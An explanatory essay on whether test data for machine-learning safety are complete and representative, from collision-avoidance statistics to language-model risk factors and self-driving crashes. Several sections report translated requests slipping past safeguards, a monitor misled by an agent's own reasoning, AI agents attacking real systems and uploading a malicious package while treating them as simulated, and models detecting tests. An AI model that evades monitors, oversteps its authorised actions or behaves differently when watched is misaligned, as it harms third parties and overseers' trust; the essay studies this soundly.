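The chi-squared test is a standard way to compare the two, and EASA's concept paper names it as one option. Divide the parameter's range into k bins. If pᵢ is the share of data that the target assigns to bin i, qᵢ is the share observed there, and n is the number of rows, the test statistic is

χ² = n · Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ)² / pᵢ

The test rejects the data if χ² exceeds a limit that depends on k. Because the formula multiplies the mismatch by n, a large enough dataset will fail over a difference too small to matter for almost any purpose. Suppose the intruder should be above the aircraft in 50% of rows and is above it in 50.2%. With 1,000 rows, χ² is 0.016, far below the limit of 3.84. With 1.97 million rows, it is 31.5, and the test rejects the data.

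Stefani and colleagues saw this with the time to closest approach. Its distribution was almost exactly uniform, as they wanted, but the test rejected it for every number of bins they tried. Sample size may not be the only cause, because the test assumes independent rows and the rows of a simulated encounter follow one another in time. *ForMuLA* had used the same test on the lengths of flight phases. According to Stefani and colleagues, the test sometimes rejected data there that looked right, and the small dataset made its results less reliable.

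They replaced the test with two measures that do not grow with n. Cramér's V, in the form they give, removes n from the chi-squared statistic:

V = √(χ² / n)

The Kullback-Leibler divergence compares the shares by their ratio:

D = Σ pᵢ · ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

V and D are both 0 for a perfect match. In the example with 50.2%, V is 0.004 and D is 0.000008, whatever the number of rows. D is very sensitive to bins that should hold data but have hardly any. An empty bin would make it infinite, so Stefani and colleagues give each empty bin a share of one in a million. The size of this share affects the result. An empty bin that should hold 1% of the data adds 0.09 to D, but would add 0.16 if the share were one in a billion.

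EASA sets no thresholds for either measure, so Stefani and colleagues propose their own. They rate D as "excellent" below 0.05, "good" below 0.15 and a "fail" at 0.5 or more. The corresponding limits for V are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. To count as representative, a parameter must have data in every bin and be rated at least "good" on both measures, for example.

### A pass and a fail for the same data

The data again came from earlier simulations. "Range used" is the span of the data divided by the span of the ODD, so it can exceed 100% when the data extend beyond the ODD.

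| System and input | Assumed target | Range used | Bins filled | D | V as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical: relative altitude | normal | 92.96% | 89.65% | 1.0382 (fail) | 0.1682 (good) |
| Vertical: own vertical speed | normal | 87.80% | 64.35% | 1.5507 (fail) | 0.2357 (moderate) |
| Vertical: time to closest approach | uniform | 374.85% | 100% | 0.0002 (excellent) | 0.0013 (excellent) |
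| Horizontal: distance to intruder | uniform | 173.95% | 100% | 0.0236 (excellent) | 0.0212 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: bearing | uniform | 100% | 99.41% | 1.1164 (fail) | 0.2782 (moderate) |
| Horizontal: relative heading | uniform | 100% | 95.29% | 1.1599 (fail) | 0.5563 (fail) |
| Horizontal: intruder's speed | uniform | 469.36% | 100% | 0.0444 (excellent) | 0.0202 (excellent) |
| Horizontal: time to closest approach | uniform | 272.62% | 100% | 0.0019 (excellent) | 0.0060 (excellent) |

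Relative altitude shows why filling bins is not enough. The data span 93% of the range and fill about 90% of the bins, but most rows lie within 500 feet of the intruder's altitude, while the target distribution spreads across 2,800 feet in each direction. The result is a fail on divergence but good on Cramér's V. Stefani and colleagues attribute the disagreement to the empty bins, which inflate the divergence.

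A more likely explanation is that the reported V was not calculated with the printed formula. Under that formula, a V of 0.1682 would make the sum inside chi-squared only 0.028. With empty bins set to one in a million, distributions that close can't have a divergence above about 0.4, but the reported divergence is 1.04. The numbers fit much better if the calculation also divided χ² by the number of bins minus one. This is the number of degrees of freedom, and the paper's discussion mentions dividing by it. For 100 bins, the extra division makes V about ten times smaller. Without it, relative altitude has a V of about 1.7, a clear fail, and the two measures agree. The rating for distance to the intruder drops from "excellent" to "moderate", with a V of about 0.21. These undivided values are the right ones to compare with the thresholds for V, which come from a convention for the undivided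 measure.

The altitude result also depends on an assumed target. Stefani and colleagues had no operational data and based their targets on expert knowledge and engineering assumptions. They acknowledge that realistic encounters concentrate near small altitude differences, as their data do, so the broad target may be less realistic than the data that did not match it. The good results need the same caution. An "excellent" rating for time to closest approach against a uniform target confirms little, because a simulator that records at a fixed rate as that time counts down automatically produces a uniform distribution.

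The boundaries of the ODD are provisional too. For the vertical system, the completeness study uses an altitude range of 1,500 feet in each direction and times up to 60 seconds, while the representativeness study uses 2,800 feet and 40 seconds. Stefani and colleagues say that they adapted the values to their simulations and wanted to demonstrate a process. But every percentage in the table depends on the ODD. Data that span 93% of the wider altitude range would span 174% of the narrower one. For the horizontal system, the intruder's speed runs only from 845 to 868 feet per second, or about 500 to 514 knots, so even perfect scores over that range would provide no evidence about an encounter with a light aircraft.

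Checking each parameter separately also fails to show which combinations are missing. For example, if every aircraft above the intruder is climbing and every aircraft below it is descending, the altitudes and vertical speeds could each match their targets exactly, but the data would contain no aircraft moving towards the intruder's altitude. Stefani and colleagues leave such combinations to the completeness check, which can show that a combination occurs but not whether it occurs often enough.

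### Rare cells and natural frequencies

Making a dataset more complete can make it less representative. Dangerous situations, like heavy fog on the road, are too rare in natural data to test well, and adding enough of them makes them more common in the dataset than in real use. The MLEAP slides list this trade-off among the project's main lessons. They describe the complete ACAS Xu data as highly unbalanced and leave open whether the data are representative.

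Stefani and colleagues combine their two methods in a loop. They check representativeness first, then completeness, and collect more data whenever either check fails. In each round, the data added to fill empty cells can make the dataset stop matching the target distribution.

How serious this is depends on how much data each cell needs. Adding one row to each of the 74,415 empty cells would enlarge the dataset of 1.97 million rows by less than 4% and hardly change its distribution. But if a team wanted 59 examples in each of those cells, as in the stop-sign test that allows no misses, it would have to add 4.4 million rows. The proportions in the data would then depend mostly on the grid rather than on natural frequencies.

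A smaller dataset can leave a rare case almost untested. MLEAP's aircraft inspection dataset has 522 test images of dents and three of lightning strikes. A detector that got all three strikes right could still have a true error rate on strikes of up to 63%, at 95% confidence.

Using two test sets eases the conflict. One can contain a fixed number of encounters for every cell, including the rarest, to find out where the network fails. The other can be a random sample of encounters from normal operations, to estimate how often it fails in use. If the network handles 3,000 randomly sampled encounters without an error, its error rate in operation is below 0.1% with 95% confidence. But a sample of that size has a 97% chance of containing no example of a cell that occurs once in 100,000 encounters, so the team still needs the first set to test rare cells.

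Weighting the first set's results by how often each combination of inputs occurs naturally would also give an error rate in use, but this requires the joint distribution of all the inputs, which separate targets for each parameter do not provide.

Objective DM-08 refers to a single test dataset that is both complete and representative. An applicant who uses two datasets would have to agree with EASA that the two together meet the objective. The encounters in both sets also need to be independent of those used for training. Stefani and colleagues assume this independence for their own data but do not check it.

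## What changes when the input is open-ended text?

The simplified collision avoidance system has five inputs with known ranges. A language model accepts anything a person can write, along with documents, web pages and the output of other programs. Researchers have measured several risk factors for language models too. But neither physics nor an agreed ODD narrows down the possible inputs, so the factors are harder to list and much harder to cover.

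Risk factors are harder to find systematically in open-ended text than in images, because physics constrains what a camera records and nothing comparable constrains what people write. The CV-HAZOP team could follow light from its source to the camera and ask at each point what might go wrong. Fog also thickens gradually, and a detector's errors usually increase with it, whereas adding the word "not" to a request can reverse its meaning. The number of possible inputs doesn't explain the difficulty. If a model splits text into pieces from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 10¹⁰⁰ possible inputs of 20 pieces, far fewer than the number of possible images of 640 by 480 pixels.

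An analyst can instead trace how text reaches the model. It can come from the developer's instructions, the user, earlier turns of the conversation, documents, or tools such as a search engine. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (2026) describes how each tool's output joins the agent's input and affects its later actions. The agent's behaviour therefore partly determines which inputs it receives, much as the collision avoidance system's advice determined which encounters appeared in its records. Updating the model can change both how often a condition occurs, p(c), and the error rate in that condition, e(c).

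### Factors with measured effects

Safety training often works less well outside English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes a 2023 experiment in which unsafe requests got past a widely used model's safeguards less than 1% of the time in English, but 79% of the time when translated into languages with little training data. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports a smaller gap for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model. The model gave no unsafe answers to 75 English requests, but gave 35 (9.3%) to the 375 translations of those requests into five other languages. If the English rate were also 9.3%, the chance of seeing no unsafe answers in 75 independent requests would be less than 1 in 1,000. The size of the gap is less certain, because another small model labelled the answers. The highest rate, 24% on one set of Yoruba requests, comes from six answers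 labelled unsafe, which no Yoruba speaker checked.

The effect of phrasing is harder to predict. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (Zhou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from 2024 and 2025 on 370 harmful requests, each written in five forms: the standard English wording, a paraphrase, a Chinese translation, a mixture of the two languages, and an indirect question. The table gives the share of unsafe answers for three of the forms.

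| Model | Standard wording | Chinese translation | Indirect question |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 7.6% | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 6.2% | 6.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 15.1% | 10.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 7.8% | 7.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 20.0% | 6.8% |

No form was the most dangerous for every model, and most of the statistically significant changes were improvements. But these averages don't show how many failures the standard wording misses, because different requests failed in different forms. Depending on the model, 5% to 13% of the requests got a safe answer in the standard wording and an unsafe one in at least one other form. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, 27.8% of the requests failed in some form, nearly twice the 14.9% that failed in the standard wording. Chance is an unlikely explanation, because none of the safety labels changed when Zhou and colleagues sent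 the standard wording five times to two of the models.

A model that answers safely at first can still give unsafe guidance later in the conversation. For *TAF-MED*, Jamil and Schmitt (2026) wrote 500 conversations in which a user with a serious illness announces a plan to treat it without a doctor, asks for medication advice, and then asks two follow-up questions. Across eight models, 26.4% of first answers gave unsafe guidance, compared with 63.0% of second answers and 53.1% of third. Of the conversations that began with a safe answer, 61.4% later contained an unsafe one. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate, 96.2%, and Grok 4.3 had the lowest, 24.4%.

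The follow-up questions also reframed the request, for example by asking about an alternative treatment, so length alone may not explain the rise. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) found that the effect of length on truthfulness depends on the model and the set-up. Qwen2.5 became less accurate as conversations containing misleading material got longer, while Phi-4 became more accurate with length in every set-up.

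The user's situation mostly affects how much harm an answer does. It can make the same output more dangerous, as a wet road does in front of a stop sign. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked three models for health and financial advice and had another model rate the safety of each answer from 1 to 7. The answers scored about 5 when the rating model had no information about the user, and the same answers scored about 3 when it also had a profile of a highly vulnerable user. Profiles of users with low vulnerability left the scores the same or slightly higher, so having a profile did not by itself lower the scores. A gap remained even when the requests included facts that users said they would probably mention.

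Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, found the same problem in real use. They obtained 202,590 ChatGPT conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, of which 15,555 concerned health. For the 5,657 health conversations with useful history, a judge model rated the answers with and without a summary of what the user had revealed earlier. About a quarter of the conversations that looked safe without the summary were rated high-risk with it. The high-risk share rose most for fitness conversations, by 26 to 30 percentage points depending on the country. For example, advice about heavy lifting is harmless for most people but can harm someone who has just had surgery.

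These are a model's judgements of risk, and nobody recorded what happened to the users. The participants were also paid volunteers from a crowdwork platform. But the results are still a reason not to assume that newer models have removed the problem. In all four countries, the high-risk share rose with each main version from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1, although it then fell with GPT-5.2 in two of them.

Evidence about the source of the text is thinner. The clearest example is in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic gave a language-model monitor the record of an agent that had attacked real computer systems. The monitor flagged about 1% of the agent's actions when the record included the agent's written reasoning, which described the systems as simulated, and about 50% when that reasoning was removed. The actions were the same both times, so the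 agent's own text caused the difference. This is only one record, but it shows why a table of factors for a monitor needs a row for who wrote the text.

### A grid of 48,000 cells

Suppose a team draws up a table like Hawkins's for a general assistant, with twelve hazard topics, 20 languages, five ranges of conversation length, ten user situations and four input channels (the user's messages, uploaded documents, web pages and tool output). This gives

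12 × 20 × 5 × 10 × 4 = 48,000 cells

or about 28 times as many as for the stop-sign detector. With 59 tests per cell and the same 5% limit on errors as in the stop-sign example, the team would need 2,832,000 conversations. Using five wordings as another factor would raise this to 14,160,000.

Testers can run a model on millions of requests without waiting for the right conditions, as they must when testing a car in fog, so the main difficulty is checking the answers. If a person took one minute per conversation, checking the 2,832,000 conversations would take 47,200 hours, or about 26 years of full-time work. Most teams therefore use another model as the judge, and its errors may depend on the same risk factors. If the judge misses half the unsafe answers in one language, a model whose answers in that language are unsafe 9% of the time will appear to have a rate of 4.5% and to meet the 5%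 limit.

Engineers also have few cells they can safely remove. They could exclude a low sun at noon in London in midsummer because it is impossible, but almost nothing is impossible in text. A user can write in three languages at once or paste a medical record into a question about tax. Combinatorial coverage helps somewhat, because the five factors have only 958 pairs of levels, and an ideal set of 240 conversations might include them all.

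Covering pairs would still miss many failures like those Zhou and colleagues found, which depended on the particular request and its wording even when the average rate for a form hardly changed. A team could test one request about fraud in Chinese, get a safe answer, and count the pair as covered, while the next request about fraud in Chinese fails. In their experiment, testing a single form revealed on average about 53% of the requests that failed in at least one of the five forms, and testing three revealed about 85%. These percentages apply only to the five forms they chose, three of which used the same Chinese translation software, so they don't show how many failures a sixth form would add.

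### Three ways to build the list

The levels in such a grid could come from a fixed taxonomy of hazards. *AILuminate* (Mattson, Liang and Vanschoren, 2025) presents a benchmark of this kind from the industry group MLCommons. With a fixed list, companies can compare results on the same topics, and a rare but catastrophic topic stays on the list even if ordinary users never mention it. But a list of topics doesn't cover conversation length or the user's situation. *Specification-Based Testing of Large Language Models* (2026) adds that safety benchmarks usually group requests by type of unsafe behaviour. Someone therefore has to check separately whether they cover the claims in a developer's own documentation for a model.

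A taxonomy also steers attention towards requests that look harmful. Fitness advice looked like one of the safest topics in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data until the judge took the user's health into account. Translating the requests fills the language rows of the grid but may not cover the hazards that speakers of those languages face. An English request about a local law or family custom may make little sense when translated into Swahili, and the English requests won't include dangers specific to Swahili speakers.

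Automated generation can add detail. *SafetyFlow* (2025) describes a system of AI agents that built its own taxonomy of 7 dimensions, 51 categories and 265 subcategories. The privacy violations category, for example, has subcategories for health data, location data and educational records. The system produced 23,446 test requests, an average of 88 per subcategory, which would be respectable coverage if topic were the only factor. Replacing the twelve topics with the 265 subcategories would give the grid 1,060,000 cells.

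A large set of requests can still occupy a tiny part of the grid. If every request were a single message in English from a user who revealed nothing, all 23,446 would fall into 12 of the 48,000 cells. An automated search fills the cells its designers specify, so they need to specify the other factors too. If they let a language model choose the factors, the team can overlook whatever the model omits, a weakness Siddique described in AI-drafted hazard analyses.

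The third method starts with real user conversations. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella turned each conversation into an embedding, sorted those from each country into 500 small clusters, and merged the clusters into 36 to 53 topics. Unlike a taxonomy or a generator, this method provides an estimate of how often each topic occurs. They also found uses that someone listing hazards might overlook. For example, women in Nigeria asked about a dependent's health in 11% of their health conversations.

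The topic analysis left out the 5% to 9% of conversations in each country that did not fit any topic. Many of these were very short, mixed languages or contained a lot of computer code, so the first step removed some of the strangest inputs. The embeddings also used only the first ten exchanges, so a conversation that turned dangerous later would keep its earlier topic.

Rare topics disappear as well, because a type of conversation that occurs once in 100,000 would appear about twice in this collection, too seldom to form a topic. But if each of ChatGPT's 700 million weekly users in 2025 had one conversation a week, that type would occur 7,000 times a week. A sensible team would use real conversations to estimate frequencies, a taxonomy to keep rare and severe hazards on the list, and generated requests to cover the hazards on that list that the real conversations lack.

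*Who Tests the Testers?* (2026) audits three benchmarks for agents to find what they leave out, and notes that no earlier work had directly evaluated how complete such test sets are. From each benchmark, the audit extracts a short set of safety rules that covers as many of its test cases as possible. A language model then generates new cases, and the agent attempts them with the rules in its instructions. If the agent still behaves unsafely, the benchmark may be missing a hazard.

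This is a practical way to look for gaps, but a remaining failure reveals a gap in the benchmark only if the rules don't address the hazard. The agent may instead have broken a rule that does address it. The audit also can't find a hazard that its generator never produces.

*RACC* (2026) proposes a different measure, which uses a model's internal representations to judge how varied a set of safety tests is. Its experiments compare this measure with neuron coverage and check whether the score changes with the variety of risk types in the tests. Like neuron coverage, the measure can help a team discard near-copies, but its score doesn't show which languages or user situations the tests lack.

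### When being tested is a factor

For a camera, it rarely matters whether an input comes from a test or from real use, because a stop sign looks the same whoever put it there. But a language model may be able to recognise a test from its input, or the developer may tell it that it is being tested.

Anthropic's September 2026 assessment describes four incidents in which Claude models were wrongly told that they had no internet access. The models were doing cybersecurity exercises in which they had to find a hidden piece of text on a fictional target machine, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the main public repository for Python software, and 15 systems installed it. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. An internal research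 model broke into a third party's system and stopped when it concluded that its environment was real.

The first explanation, that the models attacked real systems because they mistook them for simulations, was too simple. Anthropic restarted Mythos 5 from various points in the record and edited the evidence it saw. Making it clearer that the systems were real had little effect, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Yet separate copies of the model that saw each tool's output without the earlier conversation were much more likely to interpret it as coming from a real system. The context had changed how the model interpreted the same text, and Anthropic describes the model's reasoning as biased towards continuing the task. Opus 4.7, by contrast, was much less likely to proceed when it saw clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

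Anthropic then built a simulated exercise to compare models. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had stated that at least some of what it encountered was fake. This does not prove that the same models would be harmless in surroundings they described as real, because a model could call something fake to justify an action it was already going to take. The models were also right that it was a simulation, and the software running the exercise tried to provoke harmful actions. Anthropic doesn't know how often similar conditions occur in actual use.

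Models can often tell tests from real use without being told. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, showed 12 models records of 413 tests and 333 real uses and asked questions about which was which. The models' AUC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Within each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best. Some of the clues had little to do with testing. The identity of the model that wrote the real-use records explained 11.25% of the variance in scores. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activity could separate test prompts from real ones with an AUC above 0.7 in all six models studied.

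The evidence is mixed on whether models that can recognise tests behave differently in them. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which reasoning models whose output stated that they were being tested behaved much as they otherwise would. It also cites research on a model trained to behave differently in tests, and a case in which an outside evaluator declined to give an assessment because the model under evaluation appeared to recognise the test. As with the other factors, the effect probably depends on the model and the task.

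The effect on a safety estimate can be large in either direction. Let b be the share of conversations that a model treats as tests, and let r₁ and r₂ be its rates of unsafe behaviour when it treats a conversation as a test and as real. The overall rate is

b · r₁ + (1 − b) · r₂

Suppose a model is unsafe in 2% of the conversations it treats as tests and 10% of those it treats as real. If it treats 90% of an evaluation's conversations as tests, the evaluation finds unsafe behaviour in 2.8% of them. In real use, where it mistakes only 5% of conversations for tests, the rate is 9.6%. If the 2% and 10% are swapped, the rate is 9.2% in the evaluation and 2.4% in real use. Anthropic's results suggest that a simulation can also make models behave worse, although the usual worry is that they behave better when they are being tested.

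More tests of the same kind would make the 2.8% estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the 9.6% rate in use. A team can instead treat evidence of testing as a factor in its grid, with levels such as "told it is a test", "told nothing" and "mixed signals", and compare the results. Anthropic had never tested a cybersecurity exercise that both gave mixed signals and had no permitted solution, and it has since added one. Test results are weak evidence about use if behaviour changes across these levels and stronger evidence if it doesn't, although a model may still react to a clue that the team didn't vary.

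### Can a language model have an ODD?

A car's developers can make their task smaller by restricting where it drives. *Toward comprehensive risk assessments* (Khlaaf, 2023) argued for doing the same with general AI models, by assessing the risks of each intended use separately. Aviation authorities similarly certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements, rather than a generic vehicle for every purpose. Khlaaf's proposed taxonomy covers the application, the people involved, the ways into the system, protected characteristics such as age or disability, and assets such as data. The text appeared again in June 2026 as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*.

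This makes the analysis manageable, since an assistant for booking medical appointments needs far fewer rows than a general one. But the taxonomy lists categories without setting limits. With ISO 34503, engineers can write a limit such as "rain up to 2.5 mm per hour", while the category "human health" doesn't specify whether a patient may ask the booking assistant about chest pain.

Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, define an ODD for agents with five parts: the physical surroundings, what the sensors can perceive, the context (such as the time and who is present), authorisation, and social norms such as privacy. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. One room is closed for a clinical procedure, so the software blocks that visit. The corridor to another is poorly lit but still within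 the ODD, so the robot may use it at a limited speed. The paper does not test this proposal in an experiment. The definition works best for a robot, because a sensor can measure how dark a corridor is but not whether a question intrudes on someone's privacy.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* raises the more fundamental objection that engineers often choose machine learning because they cannot fully specify the domain, so asking them to specify it defeats the purpose. The paper is about landing aircraft by camera, but the objection applies more strongly to a general assistant, because its main attraction is that people can ask it anything.

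Models also do not reliably keep to a written scope. In *OffTopicEval*, Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025) gave 20 open models instructions for 21 specialised assistants and asked them questions outside those roles. On average, the models refused 88% of plainly unrelated questions but only 29% of those reworded to look relevant. Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model was one of the strictest, refusing 76% of the reworded questions in English, but it also refused 27% of questions within its role. The largest Qwen-3 model refused 29% of the reworded questions in English and 62% in Hindi. A model is therefore not always most cautious in English, although translation may also have made the reworded questions look less relevant.

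Developers can enforce part of the boundary outside the model. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, from Singapore's media and technology regulator IMDA, has sections on choosing suitable uses for agents and limiting their permissions. Together, these steps resemble an operational design domain (ODD), and ordinary software can check permissions without interpreting any text. A booking assistant that has no access to a payment system cannot make a payment, whatever instructions it receives from a user or a web page. It can still give bad advice to a patient with chest pain, because giving advice requires no tool.

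## Why can't the list of risk factors be shown to be complete?

Testing can miss a dangerous condition because the listed factors have too many combinations to test, or because the condition depends on something that isn't on the list. A bigger budget helps only with the first problem, though people often treat the two as one. Suppose a team fills all 1,728 cells of the stop-sign table with a million images each, and every sign in them stands on a fixed post. The team still doesn't know what the car will do when a construction worker holds up a stop sign.

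### Too many images to test

A greyscale image of 640 by 480 pixels has 307,200 pixels, each with 256 possible values. Zendel and colleagues calculate that there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸¹¹ different such images. A computer testing a trillion images a second since the Big Bang would have tested fewer than 10³⁰ of them.

Software testers usually deal with large numbers of inputs by dividing them into equivalence classes, groups that the program treats the same way, and testing one input from each. If a ticket machine charges half price for anyone under 12, the ages 3 and 7 belong to the same class, and a tester can confirm this by reading the code. Nobody can read a neural network's equivalence classes from its weights. Zendel and colleagues point out that it is hard even to define mathematically all the images that show a tree.

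One image can represent a rough class, such as "undamaged sign in light rain", only if the detector responds to every image in the class in the same way. To know that it does, a team would have to know every property that affects the detector, so dividing the images correctly requires the complete list that the team lacks.

In one sense, the 307,200 pixel values are already a complete list, because they determine everything the detector receives, just as five numbers do for the collision avoidance network. But that list is useless for collecting data, since nobody can go out and collect images in which the 150,000th pixel has a value of 92. Engineers use coarser terms instead, and *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* argues that it is practically impossible to determine all the relevant properties in those terms. Nobody can show that the resulting list is complete.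 A long search that finds no new factors makes it less likely that a common, easily noticed one is missing, but it covers only the places where somebody thought to look.

### Features that nobody has named

Experts describe conditions in words that people find useful, such as rain or glare, but a model may rely on properties that no expert would think to mention. The US National Academies' report *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) gives the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that used snow in the background as evidence of a bear. People easily recognise a bear on grass, so an expert would be unlikely to list grass as a risk factor. Researchers call a feature like the snow a shortcut, because it gives the right answers in the training data but isn't part of what the model is supposed to recognise. The chest drain in the X-rays of collapsed lungs was another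 shortcut.

A hospital's scanner could become a shortcut in the same way. If one hospital treats most of the severe cases in a dataset, a model can improve its score by recognising faint traces of that hospital's scanner, which a radiologist has no reason to notice. The model would then do worse wherever the scanner and the severity of the illness aren't correlated. But a drop in performance at a new hospital doesn't prove that the model used this shortcut. The National Academies describe such drops as frequent when a system moves from a university hospital to one that treats, for example, military veterans or people in rural areas, and attribute them to the different mix of patients.

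Developers can break a shortcut they expect, for instance by adding photographs of bears on grass and dogs in snow. The National Academies note that this works only for correlations somebody has anticipated. Other tools show which parts of an image influenced an answer, but people have to go through the results, which takes a lot of work.

Snow, drains and scanners all have names, so a team can add each one to its list after discovering it. Adversarial examples are harder to list. *Software Risk and Autonomy* (Koopman, 2018) shows a picture of a bus that a network no longer recognises after a change too faint to see without magnification. No ordinary word describes the pattern of changes, which can only be described by a long list of the altered pixels.

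A team could still add a row for "adversarial change", with levels for the size of the alteration. Mathematical methods can certify some networks against every alteration below a given size. But according to the National Academies, these methods cover only narrow families of changes and don't scale to large networks. Researchers have also fooled vision systems with stickers on real objects. On RobustBench, a standard test of resistance to adversarial attacks, the best models had not got much above 70% accuracy under attack by the time of the 2025 report.

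Adversarial examples are the clearest proof that a property can cause errors even if nobody has named it. They are much weaker evidence that unnamed properties cause much harm on ordinary roads, because someone normally has to construct them, and without an attacker their probability p(c) may be close to zero.

### Harmless alone, harmful together

Koopman's *Software Risk and Autonomy* also describes a detector that missed a person standing next to a light pole, though neither people nor poles are unusual. Koopman's 2026 essay *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* gives a more elaborate example with a stop sign, a pole and a pedestrian, all of which any good training set contains. If the pedestrian is resting a hand on a fixed signpost, the car should stop, let the person cross and drive on. If the person is a construction worker holding the sign on a loose pole, the car has to wait until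 the worker turns the sign round. Koopman made up these two scenes to explain the problem and didn't measure how often cars confuse them.

Real accidents can involve several ordinary conditions too. On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the accident happened at drop-off time, with other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, and the child ran out from behind one of those vehicles. Waymo reported minor injuries. NHTSA opened an investigation, which doesn't mean that the taxi made a mistake. A competent analyst would probably have listed every one of these conditions.

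A team can miss risk factors because there are too many combinations of properties to test. If two factors are already in the table, so is their combination, and the only difficulty is the number of cells. But engineers must first decide which factors to include, and a property may raise the error rate only in combination with another. Suppose a detector misses 2% of pedestrians in ordinary scenes, 2% of those in dark clothing and 2% of those in front of a dark car, but 40% of those in dark clothing in front of a dark car. An engineer who varies one property at a time will measure 2% every time and leave both off the list. Testing pairs would reveal the problem, but 100 candidate properties form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, even before the engineer divides them into levels.

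### Levels between the levels

Even when a factor is on the list, its levels can leave out a condition that falls between them. In Koopman's example, a car has learned from many recordings of dry roads and wet roads, but few of roads that are damp after rain, so it might treat a damp road as dry or wet. Adding "damp" as a level fixes this case, but the team can always divide the range further.

Whether a factor needs finer levels depends on how smoothly the error rate changes between them. Suppose a team tests a detector at every 5 degrees of sun height, and the error rate never changes by more than one percentage point per degree. The rate at any untested height between two tested ones can then be at most 2.5 points above the nearest measured rate, so finer levels would add little. The National Academies describe safety as depending on an assumption of this kind. The assumption is risky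 for neural networks, because small changes that don't alter what an image shows can have large effects on the output. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* describes a case in which adding a guitar to a picture of a monkey made a model label the monkey as a person.

### Changes in the world and the software

Even a complete list would go out of date. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* mentions changes of season, ageing sensors, new fashions and new technology. A new kind of vehicle can appear on roads inside a car's ODD, and the developers then have to collect images of it, retrain the detector and perhaps change how the car behaves around it. To show that a list will stay complete, they would have to predict everything that might appear during the car's working life.

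An update to the software can also make an old condition dangerous. Waymo described a case in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its taxis had long been designed to avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users would do. After that, a taxi waiting for a school bus to load or unload children sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus, and drove on while the stop arm was still out. The buses and the rules had not changed, but the update had raised the error rate.

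This changes which candidate factors are dangerous. It doesn't necessarily make the list of candidates longer, since any sensible list would already have included school buses.

### Were the factors on the list?

Real incidents provide a rough test of these arguments. In each one, a factor that contributed to the failure may have been missing from the list, listed but missing from the data, or listed and well covered by the data. Companies rarely publish what their training data contain, so outsiders often find it hard to tell the last two cases apart.

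On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car with Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed how the software had classified her:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
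| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

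Whenever the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, so it could not calculate where she was heading. It predicted a collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had designed the software to then wait one second before braking, because the company was worried about false alarms. The car was travelling at about 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

The software never classified her as a pedestrian. The NTSB found that the system's design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Jaywalking was therefore an unlisted risk factor, but it would have been easy to list. Signs beside the road told people not to cross there, and a brick pattern on the central strip looked like a footpath. The crash is good evidence that lists have gaps, but not that the gaps are unavoidable. Uber's test cars had driven this 11.2-mile route about 50,000 times, or roughly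 560,000 miles, and the design still did not account for jaywalking.

The missing factor was one of several causes. The operator, who was supposed to be watching the road, was streaming a television show, and the car's factory-fitted emergency braking was off. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with that system working perfectly, the car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. A second system can sometimes make up for a factor that the first system's designers left out.

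The school bus failures were different because the taxis were designed to stop for school buses. The first known case was on 22 September 2025. By mid-November, police had issued 12 citations, and Waymo had updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. There were no collisions. But when NHTSA opened an inquiry into the remedy on 6 November 2026, it said most of the incidents it had identified came after the update. The NTSB has also been investigating cases in Austin, Texas, from January 2026.

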